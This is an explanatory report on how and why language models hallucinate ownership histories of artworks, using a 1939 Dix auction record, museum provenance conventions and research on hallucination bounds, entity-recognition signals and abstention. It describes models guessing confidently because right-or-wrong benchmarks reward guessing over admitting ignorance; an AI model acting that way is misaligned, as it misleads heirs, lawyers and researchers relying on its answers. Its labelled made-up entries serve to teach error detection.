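# How language models invent auction lots, dealers and collections in object histories

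## What is an object history, and what is an invented entry?

An object history, which museums and dealers usually call provenance, is the record of an object's owners, locations and transfers from its making or finding to the present. It is a list in which each entry states one owner, sale or transfer, such as a collector in Chicago, a bequest to a museum, or a lot (a numbered item in an auction) at a sale in Lucerne. Curators, dealers, insurers, lawyers and the heirs of dispossessed families use these lists and can now ask a language model, a program such as ChatGPT that generates text from patterns learned in training, to find or complete one. The answer may have the right form even if no record supports it. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. An invented entry is a hallucination that describes an owner, a sale or a mark for which no record exists.

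### What the history is for

The practice is centuries old. In *Hidden Value*, Rother, Mariani and Koss (2023) trace it to the wish to authenticate works of art and establish their value. They write that a bare list of names may once have been enough for that, but the standard today is closer to that of a science, and readers expect documents.

Legal title, the right of ownership that a seller can pass on, also depends on the list. A later buyer can lose an object because of a theft anywhere in the chain, even if they bought it in good faith. American museums therefore look closely at the Nazi years. The Philadelphia Museum of Art's *Provenance Research* page describes a continuing check of European works that could have changed hands on the Continent between 1932 and 1946. Two paintings in the museum, one by Corot and one by Courbet, turned out to have been looted from Jewish owners. The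 Allies had returned both after the war, before the collector Louis E. Stern bought them, so the museum did not have to give them back. If a model invented a restitution entry for a looted painting that was never returned, that single entry would make the painting appear to be legally owned.

With antiquities, the worry is more often illegal digging and export, so the first entry matters most. The Getty Museum's history of a Roman mosaic floor begins with its discovery in 1899 on the property of C. Grange at Saint-Romain-en-Gal in France, then records that Grange sold the right to excavate and lift the mosaics in 1911. These entries show who had the right to dig and in which country, information that is missing when an antiquity's history starts in a dealer's showroom.

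An object's history also affects its price. Dea Sula, writing for the Center for Art Law in 2023, points out that a link to a particular artist can separate a work worth millions from a reproduction worth a fraction of that, and that a weak history raises questions about theft and can stop a sale. Sula adds that even a good history does not prove a work authentic, because it may be an accurate history of a different picture.

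### One auction record, field by field

*Retrieval-augmented generation for natural language art provenance searches* (Henrickson, Atwell and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for old German auction catalogues and prints one record in full, for a painting by Otto Dix. A rough English translation follows.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Auction house | Fischer |
| Sale date | 30 June 1939 |
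| Artist | Dix, Otto |
| Title | *Mutter und Kind* (Mother and Child) |
| Description | A blonde woman, seated facing the viewer before a dark, ivy-covered wall, her dark jacket open; on her lap a baby in a vermilion knitted jacket; blue sky at upper right |
| Signature | Lower right: OD 1924 |
| Material and size | Oil on canvas, 76/70 cm |
| Collection | Königsberg in Prussia, municipal art collections |
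| Object type | Painting |
| Source | Link to the scanned catalogue at Heidelberg University Library |

A reader can use the house and the date to check whether the sale took place. INHA's *The Auction in Lucerne, June 1939* describes how the Theodor Fischer Gallery put up 125 works from German museums that day, and Proveana's *Gemälde und Plastiken moderner Meister aus deutschen Museen*, an entry in a German provenance database, gives the reference for the printed catalogue. The day and month matter as much as the year, because "Fischer, 1939" could also refer to a second sale. The title page of Galerie Fischer's *Mobiliar des Herrn Reichenbach, St. Gallen* (1939) announces that sale, which ran from 23 to 26 August and also included paintings by old and new masters.

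The artist and title narrow the search less than one might expect, because painters have depicted mothers and children for centuries and Dix had several works in the sale. The *Catalogue des œuvres vendues par la Galerie Fischer à Lucerne*, a scholarly reconstruction of the sale, lists his painted plaster bust of Nietzsche as lot 35, his portrait of the dancer Anita Berber as lot 36 and his double portrait of his parents as lot 37.

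The description in the middle of the record ties it to one canvas. Anyone with the painting or a decent photograph can look for the ivy, the vermilion jacket, the patch of sky and the monogram with its year, and anyone with the painting can measure it. The size needs some care, since "76/70" does not indicate which figure is the height. Henrickson and colleagues note that other catalogues in the same data put letters before the numbers to settle this, or separate the numbers with a colon.

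The word "Königsberg" lets a reader check the entry against a separate document. In 1937 the Nazi government began to strip German museums of modern art that it called degenerate, and it later sold some of that art abroad for foreign currency. The propaganda ministry's inventory of the confiscations, typed in about 1941–42, survives in London. According to the V&A's *'Entartete Kunst'* page, the inventory is arranged by city, then museum, then artist, and gives each work's inventory number, title, technique and, where they apply, the dealer, the price and a letter for its fate. Königsberg is in the second volume, which covers Göttingen to Zwickau. A matching Dix oil there would be stronger evidence than a second copy of the auction catalogue, because the inventory comes from a different set of papers. Even so, research has found the inventory incomplete and at times incorrect, according to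 the V&A's *History on a page*.

A museum's name in a record doesn't prove that the museum owned the work. The Philadelphia Museum of Art has a Mondrian and an El Lissitzky that Nazi officials took from the walls of the Hanover museum in 1937. Neither belonged to Hanover. The Lissitzky was on loan from a museum in Halle, and the Mondrian most likely belonged to the artist. Sales of works seized this way are usually defended as legal on the grounds that the German state was selling its own property, but that argument does not apply in the same way to a painting on loan from a living artist.

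The record as printed has no lot number, price or buyer. It supports the statement that Fischer offered the painting on 30 June 1939, but not that anyone bought it. In the same sale, the Nietzsche bust and the Berber portrait did not sell, while the portrait of the parents went to the Kunstmuseum Basel for 2,100 Swiss francs. Dix later bought the Berber portrait back. Even a published result can mislead, because auction houses and sellers sometimes withdraw lots or quietly buy them back, as Rother and colleagues observe. The next place to look for the missing details is the scan, so the link at the bottom of the record may be its most useful field.

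### Dealers, stock books, marks and archives

Auctions are only part of any object history. Most histories also name dealers, but a named dealer did not always own the work. Philadelphia writes "with", as in "with Ambroise Vollard", because the dealer may only have held the work on consignment for somebody else. The National Gallery of Art in Washington puts dealers, auction houses and agents in parentheses to distinguish them from private owners, according to its *Reading Collection Information* page.

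A dealer named in an object history may have kept a stock book, a ledger of what the firm bought and sold, usually with a stock number for each object. Under the cataloguing standard in Getty's *Ownership/Collecting History*, cataloguers should name the dealers who included a work in their inventories. The Getty Provenance Index, the database from which the Dix record comes, holds stock books as well as sale catalogues. A stock number points to one line in one ledger, so a researcher with access to the ledger can check whether that line describes the object.

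An object can carry physical evidence of its history, such as a collector's mark, which is a stamp, label or inscription that an owner put there, most often on a drawing or print. Sheets also carry other marks, which a cataloguer can honestly transcribe without explaining. Kornfeld's *Mutzli II (Frau Dix)* (2023), a sale listing for a Dix watercolour, identifies "22 / 137" as the work number but gives "12" at upper left and "7.B.11" at lower centre without an explanation. Someone may one day connect these marks to an inventory, but an assistant should have that inventory before it confidently names the collector behind "7.B.11".

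An archive reference, like a stock number, identifies a specific record. The Getty Museum's page shows a carved Roman gem and its property card from one of the depots where the Allies gathered displaced art after the Second World War. The reference is Bundesarchiv B323/652, with the number 3877 for the museum that Hitler planned in Linz. Anyone can check the reference by ordering the file from the German Federal Archives.

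Some museums show this kind of support entry by entry. In the Art Institute of Chicago's history of a Picasso drawing, which Rother and colleagues use as their example, the word "[invoice]" follows both the dealer Paul Rosenberg's purchase from the artist in 1950 and the sale to Samuel Marx on 21 November 1951. A museum employee has seen an invoice for each transaction. Most entries in most histories have no such note.

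### How published histories mark gaps and doubt

A gap is a period for which an object's owner or location is unknown, and nearly every old object has one. The National Gallery of Australia's *How to Read Provenance Information* page calls an unbroken chain of possession "extremely rare". War, disaster and neglect have destroyed records, and some sellers insist on anonymity.

Many English-language museums follow the American Alliance of Museums' 2001 guide, in which punctuation shows how an object changed hands. A semicolon between two owners means that the object passed directly from one to the other. A period means that it did not, or that nobody knows whether it did. For example, "Collector A, Berlin; Collector B, Paris" records a direct transfer, while "Collector A, Berlin. Collector B, Paris" leaves open whether there was one. A person or program tidying up the text can easily swap the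 two marks and so change the recorded history.

Words and dates also help show what is known about an object's ownership. At the Getty, "by 1955" means that a collection had the object in 1955 and may have acquired it earlier, while "still in 1955" leaves open when the object left. The Indianapolis Museum of Art at Newfields uses "probably" and "possibly" only for uncertain information, according to its *Provenance research* page. The Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, according to the documentation in *Provenance patterns*, marks a gap with an ellipsis and an uncertain transfer with a question mark. "Private collection" is more ambiguous. At the Getty it can mean that the museum does not know the owner's name, or that it knows the name and has promised not to print it.

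The Kunstpalast's page for another Dix portrait, *Bildnis des Malers Franz Radziwill*, is an example of an object history that marks its gaps. The city of Düsseldorf owned the picture from 1928 until the confiscation of July 1937, which has its own inventory number, 16181. From 1938 the picture was in storage at Schönhausen palace in Berlin, until a date given only as "?". After a "[...]", the page lists a Berlin owner, Conrad Doebbeke, for "at least 1953". Another "[...]" follows, and then the museum bought the picture back through the Cologne auction house Lempertz on 28 October 1958 (auction 451, lot 79). The two bracketed ellipses are the most informative part because they show a researcher where more work is needed.

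Dix dated the Kornfeld watercolour 1922, but its object history starts with a Munich auction in 1965, lot 1217, and continues through a gallery to two unnamed private collections. The history has no entry for the 43 years before the auction, which include the Nazi period, and it doesn't mark the gap.

No convention is universal, and some of them collide. Square brackets hold life dates in Indianapolis, details of a public sale at the Getty, the word "invoice" in Chicago and a gap in Düsseldorf. The Düsseldorf semicolons do not promise a direct transfer either, since they stand on both sides of the gaps. A reader has to know whose rules apply before the punctuation means anything. (How best to record uncertainty is a research question of its own.)

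### Five kinds of error

A model's answer about an object's past can go wrong in at least five ways. All the examples here are made up.

- An owner or dealer who never existed. Made-up example: "with Galerie Torvald Lenz, Berlin, by 1931."
- A sale that never took place. Made-up example: "Galerie Fischer, Lucerne, 25 December 1939, lot 212." The house is real, and the Christmas Day auction is not.
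- A misattached record, meaning a real sale, dealer or mark wrongly assigned to the object in question. Made-up example: "Otto Dix, *Mutter und Kind*: Galerie Fischer, Lucerne, 30 June 1939, lot 37, CHF 2,100." Everything after the title is genuine, but the lot and the price belong to the portrait of Dix's parents.
- An altered detail, such as a date or lot number, in an otherwise correct entry. Made-up example: "Otto Dix, *Mutter und Kind*: Galerie Fischer, Lucerne, 23 August 1939."
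- A gap written over as continuous ownership. Made-up example, for the Radziwill portrait: "Schönhausen palace, Berlin, from 1938; private collection, Berlin, until 1958."

Strictly, only the phantom dealer and the phantom sale are invented entries. They are also probably the easiest errors to catch, at least in a well-documented market, because a search for the name or the date finds nothing. The misattached record is harder to catch. A search finds a real catalogue and a real lot with the right price, and only comparing the description with the object exposes the mistake. The altered date in the example is also somewhat hard to catch, because Fischer really was holding a sale that day.

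Misattachment is also an old human problem, and specialists can put a lot of work into a single case. Kunstmuseum Bern (2021) used part of a long report to weigh the matches and mismatches between one work and the Dix watercolours listed in a catalogue of the Berlin auctioneer Max Perl and in the inventory of the collector Ismar Littmann. The identification mattered beyond scholarship because, as the report goes on to discuss, the Prussian secret police made a seizure at Perl's premises in February 1935.

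An overwritten gap differs from the other kinds because it may contain no false name. "Private collection, Berlin" could even be true for some of those years. The entry does harm by removing the question marks, which gave researchers a reason to ask where the portrait was between 1938 and 1953.

### Hallucination and forgery

False histories are much older than language models, and forgers wrote many of them. A forger intends to deceive and usually makes a document to do it, such as a letter on old paper, a gallery label for the back of a frame or a collector's stamp. A chatbot can give a false history to a user who has no such intent. Someone who inherits a drawing might ask in good faith who owned it before the war and receive a plausible but invented answer. That person has not forged anything, and may have only a sentence of text rather than a false document.

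An examiner may be able to detect a forged invoice from its ink, paper or typeface. A sentence on a screen offers no such physical evidence, so the examiner can only compare it with the ledger, catalogue or file that should support it. If it names no source, the examiner has nothing to check it against. A seller who comes to doubt such a sentence but prints it in a listing anyway is deliberately deceiving the buyer, whoever or whatever wrote it.

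## Why do language models invent sales, dealers and collections?

### How a model writes an entry

A language model writes an entry one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software picks one, usually one of the most likely. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one.

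Suppose an heir asks a language model who sold a small German drawing before the war, and the answer so far reads "Galerie Fischer, Lucerne,". In sale entries a date usually follows the city, so the model adds a date and then the word "lot", which needs a number after it. If the training text repeated this drawing's entry often enough, one number has most of the probability. Otherwise the probability may be spread over a few hundred numbers, but the model still picks one, and the heir can't tell the difference from the lot number alone.

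Once a model has started a sentence about an object's sale, dealer or collection, it is likely to finish it, even with invented details. Writers rarely break off a sentence to admit that they don't know how it ends, so a model trained on their text gives such an admission a very low probability, as Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku as a base model, so that it continued a text instead of answering as an assistant. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball" and went on to describe the game. Sentences that begin this way nearly always end in a sport, so a sport was the likely continuation even with no information about the man.

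Language models invent sales, dealers and collections because of the kinds of fact in their training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that writing one word at a time is not itself the cause, and note that people also speak this way. Their statistical results hold for any program fitted to a large body of text, whatever order it writes in.

### Regular form, one-off facts

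The form of an entry is easy to learn because museums, dealers and auction houses have printed it so many times. House, city, date and lot come in a familiar order, and phrases such as "by descent to" and "private collection" recur on thousands of pages. The facts in an entry recur much less. A few sales, such as Fischer's of June 1939, turn up in many books and websites. Most lots probably appear in only one catalogue, though nobody seems to have counted, and a model's training text may lack that catalogue. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument. They argue that recurring patterns such as grammar need not produce errors, while one-off details produce errors that training on text alone cannot avoid.

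A lot number is close to what this literature calls an arbitrary fact, one that nobody can work out from other facts, but catalogues do have some order. Three of Dix's works in the 1939 sale had consecutive numbers, so lot 38 would be a sensible guess for a fourth, and a sensible guess that is wrong is harder to catch than an implausible one.

Kalai and Vempala proved a lower limit on how often a base model states false facts of this kind. The proof uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a researcher copies 1,000 sale entries at random from everything in print, and 300 of them describe a sale that appears only once in the sample. By Turing's estimate, about 30% of the next entries the researcher copies will describe sales that are not in the sample.

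A base model is in a similar position, with its training text as the pile. That text contains no information about roughly 30% of the facts that more text of the same kind would state. A well-trained base model still gives specific details about as often as real text does. Catalogues routinely state lot numbers, so the model does too. There are hundreds of wrong numbers for every right one, so nearly all the numbers it gives for sales missing from its training text are false.

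Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to cover questions and the answer "I don't know", which the 2023 version left out. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with a real answer. E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. For a language model, δ is the gap between how often the model produces the answers it rates as fairly probable and how often real text contains them. The usual training objective pushes δ towards zero.

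In a made-up example, a model is trained on 100 million examples that each state a lot number, and 30% of them concern an object and sale that appear only once. Every question has at least 499 wrong answers, and δ is 0.01. The limit is 0.30 − 0.004 − 0.015 − 0.01, or about 0.27, so the model answers at least 27% of such questions falsely. With one million examples, the 0.015 term grows to 0.118 and the limit falls to about 17%. The popular version, that the error rate is at least the share of examples seen only once, is therefore a good approximation only when the training set is large and the model is well calibrated.

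The theorem also makes some generous assumptions. It assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask the same mix of questions as the text contains. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is drawn at random, independently of the answers to other questions. Real provenance work breaks all of these assumptions, mostly in ways that lead to more errors. Published histories contain mistakes, one sale can go by several names, and people seldom ask a chatbot about the owners of a picture whose history is widely published. The order inside catalogues, however, reduces errors by making some guesses better than chance.

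The 2023 framework also defines truth oddly. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, explains that the framework counts any statement as a "fact" if it belongs to the source of the training text. By that standard, a real sale recorded only in an unpublished stock book would count as a hallucination if a model happened to state it.

Controlled simulations fit the theory. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once in training. Making the model less calibrated lowered the rate. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, halved hallucination in some cases.

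### Well-known facts also go wrong

The bound does not apply to famous sales. Kalai and Vempala make this point about academic references, which chatbots notoriously invent. Most published articles appear many times online, in indexes and on their authors' own pages, so there is no statistical reason for a model to make up their titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may do so because their capacity is limited and they have to store much else.

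The closest measurements also come from academic publishing, so they are only indirect evidence about object histories. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. All three models are older than today's best, and they had no access to search. The error rate was the share of all names, true or generated, that were either invented or missing. For papers with at most two citations, it was above 98% for every model. For the most cited papers, it fell to about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. Each doubling of a paper's citations cut the odds of an error by roughly a third.

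A follow-up test suggests that the model had stored many of the missing names in some form. When GPT-4o had to pick the right author list from four, it scored 79% after correction for lucky guesses, even on papers with at most two citations. Its score fell when the wrong lists included real collaborators of the first author, but stayed far above chance. If sale records behave the same way, a model might pick a real buyer from a list but fail to produce the name unaided. Using such lists to check a buyer's name would be risky, though, because anyone who supplies four candidates has already assumed that one of them is right.

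### Why guessing survives later training

Before releasing a base model as a chatbot, developers train it further to follow instructions and, among other things, to avoid confident falsehoods. This stage is called post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks used to evaluate models work against that last aim. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

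Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or a blank scores zero. A model with a 10% chance of giving the right lot number therefore scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and zero if it leaves a blank. A guess never scores lower on average than a blank, however small its chance of being right. A developer who picks the version with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses.

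Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in tests and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point, and "I don't know" still earns zero. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). Answering beats abstaining when this score is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

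For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which must be a mistake, because a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence. The table shows the expected score for stating a lot number under each scheme. "I don't know" scores zero under both.

| Confidence in the lot number | Right-or-wrong marking | Penalty of 3 for an error |
|---|---|---|
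| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of any model's behaviour it explains. Companies don't publish everything they reward in training, and a developer can penalise false answers in private however public tests score them. The argument does explain why a model might give a lot number when "a Swiss sale, probably before the war" would be more honest, since exam-style marking seldom gives credit for a partial answer.

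### Familiar names

Another part of the explanation concerns how models process names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied small open models from Google and Meta using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many signals that researchers can try to interpret. They counted the name of a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some signals responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" set off a known-name signal, while "Turquoise Submarine" set off an unknown-name signal.

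The signals affect whether a model answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name signal in the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name signal made it decline slightly less often, and in one case led it to invent details about a nonexistent player, "Wilson Brown".

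Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model acts as an assistant, signals that favour "I can't answer" seem to be active by default, and signals for familiar names suppress them. Haiku declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, but it named an apparently random sport when the researchers artificially switched on the familiar-name signals.

The most useful case for object histories is an error that the researchers did not induce. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Haiku answered that it could not confidently name one. In the Karpathy case, several signals that mark a name as familiar were weakly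 active, and strongly suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer.

This explanation of invented dealer records is inference, since none of these researchers tested dealers or collectors. A name such as Paul Rosenberg or Galerie Fischer appears often in writing about art, so a model may treat it as familiar. But that writing may not cover the dealer's individual transactions. A question about what Rosenberg did with one minor drawing could then trigger the familiar-name signals even though the model has no record of the transaction, and the model would fill in a plausible year and buyer. The Karpathy answer resembles a record attached to the wrong person. On this reasoning, models may be more likely to invent transactions for half-familiar dealers than for completely obscure ones.

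That conclusion is tentative. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name that fell between known and unknown, a group that would include half-familiar dealers. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to alter the signals by unusually large amounts to change the answers, and strengthening the unknown-name signals was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan.

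Evidence from programming suggests that models don't reliably question unfamiliar names. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested how models respond to requests involving things that don't exist, such as fictional software packages. Nearly every model treated plausible-looking fictional packages as real, and models were about seven times more likely to accept a correctly spelled fictional name than a misspelled real one. A model might accept a made-up Berlin gallery with a believable German name in the same way.

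A model's confidence doesn't help much to tell these cases apart. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared real and invented names inside Phi-2, a small model. Real names called up facts, such as alternating current for Tesla, while the invented "Halvard Kessler" called up only fragments of names and junk. But the spread of the model's next-token probabilities was not enough on its own to distinguish confident recall from confident hallucination. The heir's "lot 212" may therefore have come from a model that rated a few hundred numbers about equally likely, or from one that strongly favored the wrong number.

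### How the question adds pressure

People who ask about an object usually have a story about it. A typical request might read, "My grandfather bought this from Paul Rosenberg in 1938. Can you fill in the details?" The question assumes the story is true, and a helpful reply supplies a month, a price or a stock number. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work on health questions in which models agreed with a user's claim more often when the question presupposed it more strongly, even if the claim was false. That finding is about health, but family stories about art are also claims that the user already half believes.

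Asking for a complete chain, such as every owner from 1880 to the present, creates a different problem, because a list with a gap looks like a failure to follow the instruction. In Zhong and colleagues' authorship test, the instructions required a list of names and offered no way to say "unknown". For papers with one author, the models produced 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were false. Errors were also more common further down the list. In answers from GPT-4o with at least one correct author, 34% of the names in first place were wrong, compared with 76% of those in tenth place. Ownership chains differ from author lists, and nobody has checked whether their later entries are worse. But a model that adds co-authors to a short list could plausibly also add a private collection to a short history.

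Leading questions about marks may be the most likely to produce an invented name. Someone who asks "Which collector used this stamp?" assumes that the stamp belonged to a collector, but it could be a dealer's stock number, a customs mark or a framer's label. If it wasn't a collector's stamp, any name given in answer is wrong. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. The person asking about the stamp can't know that their question has the same problem. Asking "What could this mark be?" leaves room for the other possibilities.

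*New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), a commentary on AI and misinformation, cites research suggesting that vague or conflicting prompts make invented content more likely. "Tell me about my Dix watercolour" is vague because Dix made many watercolours, and the model may describe the history of a different one.

The wording of a request can strongly affect how often a model hallucinates. In the programming tests of *Refusing the Impossible*, the request was more than twice as good a predictor of hallucination as the choice of model. Requests phrased as a casual question or as a learner's question produced the fewest hallucinations, but the rates were still 44% and 43%. Tone alone may matter less. When Zhong and colleagues tried emotional and authoritative versions of their prompt on DeepSeek-R1, the link between obscure papers and wrong authors stayed essentially the same. Urging a chatbot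 to be careful probably helps less than removing an unsupported premise from the question.

### Does a model have to answer?

Language models tend to guess when they don't know an answer, but they can also say that they don't know. A model has to produce some text, and that text can be "I don't know who owned this before 1965." Wilkins reports in *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art* that an analyst at the art research firm Flynn and Giovani told the *Financial Times* that AI "has to come up with an answer" and will guess if it has enough information. This is a fair description of the tendency but is wrong about how models work.

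Haiku, for example, declined to name Michael Batkin's sport even though the user had demanded a one-word answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday only "if you know", but it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Researchers disagree about whether language models will always hallucinate. Shao calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable" and expects them to persist as long as models work by predicting the next token. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the company's research, says they are not inevitable, because a model can say that it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues show that this is possible by describing a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program would never hallucinate, but it would be close to useless for provenance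 research. The mathematics supports OpenAI on the narrow point, since the lower limit on errors applies to calibrated base models and developers can move away from calibration in post-training. Shao's position is a better guide to what an heir should expect from a chatbot today.

Part of the difficulty seems to be turning a model's internal signals into a decision not to answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on questions that had no available answer. Some concerned things that nobody knows. Others came with a text that lacked the necessary information, much like a dossier (the file of documents supporting an object's history) that never names the buyer. Just before each model began to write, the researchers compared its score for the most likely opening of an admission, such as "Insufficient evidence", with its score for the most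 likely opening of anything else. The comparison matched what the model then did in about 98% of cases.

On average, the scores leaned further towards abstaining when a question had no answer, so the models had some information that it was unanswerable. The scores still favoured answering in 27% of those cases, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that favour answering tend to act early, while those that favour abstaining tend to act late and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the late components reduced false answers but never eliminated them.

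A small add-on program that read the same signals chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12 percentage points more often than the models did alone. It also cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. The models were fairly small, and the study did not cover wrong answers to questions that do have an answer. A request for a lot number that exists in a catalogue the model never saw is arguably such a question.

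Training can change the behaviour directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a reward for saying "I don't know" and found that the size of the reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. A fixed reward sets the same trade-off for every user, but a student browsing for leads (unverified suggestions about where to look) can tolerate more wrong guesses than a lawyer preparing a restitution claim. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore trains models to follow a confidence threshold that the user states in the prompt, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. It notes that an earlier attempt failed because the model did not learn to adjust its behaviour to the threshold.

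## How often does this happen?

No one seems to have published a count of how often language models invent entries in object histories, such as dealers, sales or collectors' marks. Several published figures on archives, auction catalogues or museum objects could be mistaken for such a count, but they all measure something else.

### Archives and libraries

In its *Important notice* of December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned researchers that chatbots may give them false references to its archives. These can include invented catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms that never existed. An invented catalogue number is much like an invented lot number, since both appear to identify one item in a real institution's records. But the ICRC doesn't say how many false references it has seen, or how many genuine ones chatbots supply. It also says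 that chatbots cannot indicate that no information exists, but they sometimes do.

Archives would find it hard to count invented references because, as the ICRC explains, a search can also fail when the citation is incomplete or another institution holds the document. According to heise's *AI*, a German news report on the ICRC's notice, librarians have to search for a while before they can tell that a title does not exist.

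The Library of Virginia estimates that 15% of the reference questions it receives by email come from ChatGPT. This is a share of questions, not a hallucination rate, and a question that a chatbot wrote may cite only real documents. To get a rate, the library would have to count the references in those emails and how many were invented. Even that rate would probably be too high for chatbot references in general, because people who find their document without help have less reason to write to a librarian.

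### Auction pages and museum objects

The closest study to the auction record is *Lot Machine* (Zinnen, Mund and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well models turn scanned pages of old German sale catalogues into structured records, using 1,378 lots on 152 pages. Its main score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the model's fields match a human annotator's. The score covers only lots whose numbers appear in both versions, so it leaves out any lot that the model made up. Every model scored lower when the unmatched lots were counted too. The best, Mistral-OCR, fell from 0.87 to 0.69, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 fell from 0.72 to 0.50.

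That drop doesn't show how often models invent lots either. The scores measure similarity, and Zinnen and colleagues attribute the extra lots mainly to parts of a catalogue's layout that models mistake for separate objects. Software can remove many of these by discarding lots without a number. The models were also given the catalogue page, unlike a chatbot that answers an heir from memory. But the catalogues do show how a model could attach a record to the wrong artist. An artist's name at the top of a block can apply to every lot below it, and a model may not apply it to all of them.

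In a second test, *Pothen* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed nine models photographs of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty and asked for each object's title, culture, period, place of origin and creator. Another language model, which the researchers had checked against human markers, compared the answers with the museums' records. Average scores per field ranged from 36% to 50%, but the models got all five fields right for only 2% to 8% of objects. Most of the models were small, and none was among the leading models of late 2026.

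*Pothen* tests models on where an object came from and who made it, not who owned it. Its most relevant result is for fields the museum had left empty, where an answer scored a point if it admitted uncertainty and nothing if it was definite. The models earned the point in 65% of 2,791 such cases, so they gave a definite answer in about 35%. This resembles covering a gap in an ownership history, but a definite answer isn't necessarily false just because the museum left the field empty.

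Jiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1-mini to identify the specific objects in the photographs. It produced identifications for 16 of the 750, and the researchers could verify only three. Sixteen identifications from one small model are too few to estimate how often models misidentify objects, but a wrong identification is an obvious way for one object's record to be attached to another.

### An encyclopedia from memory

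In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write about a million encyclopedia articles without access to any sources. The first article was about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and later ones covered subjects that earlier articles linked to. A second model then split a random sample of the articles into single claims and compared each claim with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and had insufficient information to settle the other 30.5%. A human annotator agreed with roughly nine in ten of the second model's "supported" and "insufficient" labels.

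The 1.2% figure should not be used as an error rate for object histories. A wrong date for a famous battle can be refuted using Wikipedia, but no Wikipedia page states that a minor drawing was absent from a Berlin sale in 1931. An invented sale of that kind would be counted as unsettled, along with true facts that Wikipedia omits.

The unsettled share grew as subjects became more obscure, from 4% for articles one link away from Bush to 43% for articles six links away, while the refuted share stayed at 2% or below. The audit can't support the conclusion in *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the project's website, that the model was not stating more falsehoods about obscure subjects. Saeed and Razniewski concede in the paper's abstract that the evidence cannot distinguish rare knowledge from plausible hallucination.

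Some unsettled claims are true. Of ten claims in an article about an annual computational linguistics conference, Wikipedia supported four and neither supported nor contradicted the other six. A wider set of websites supported five of those six.

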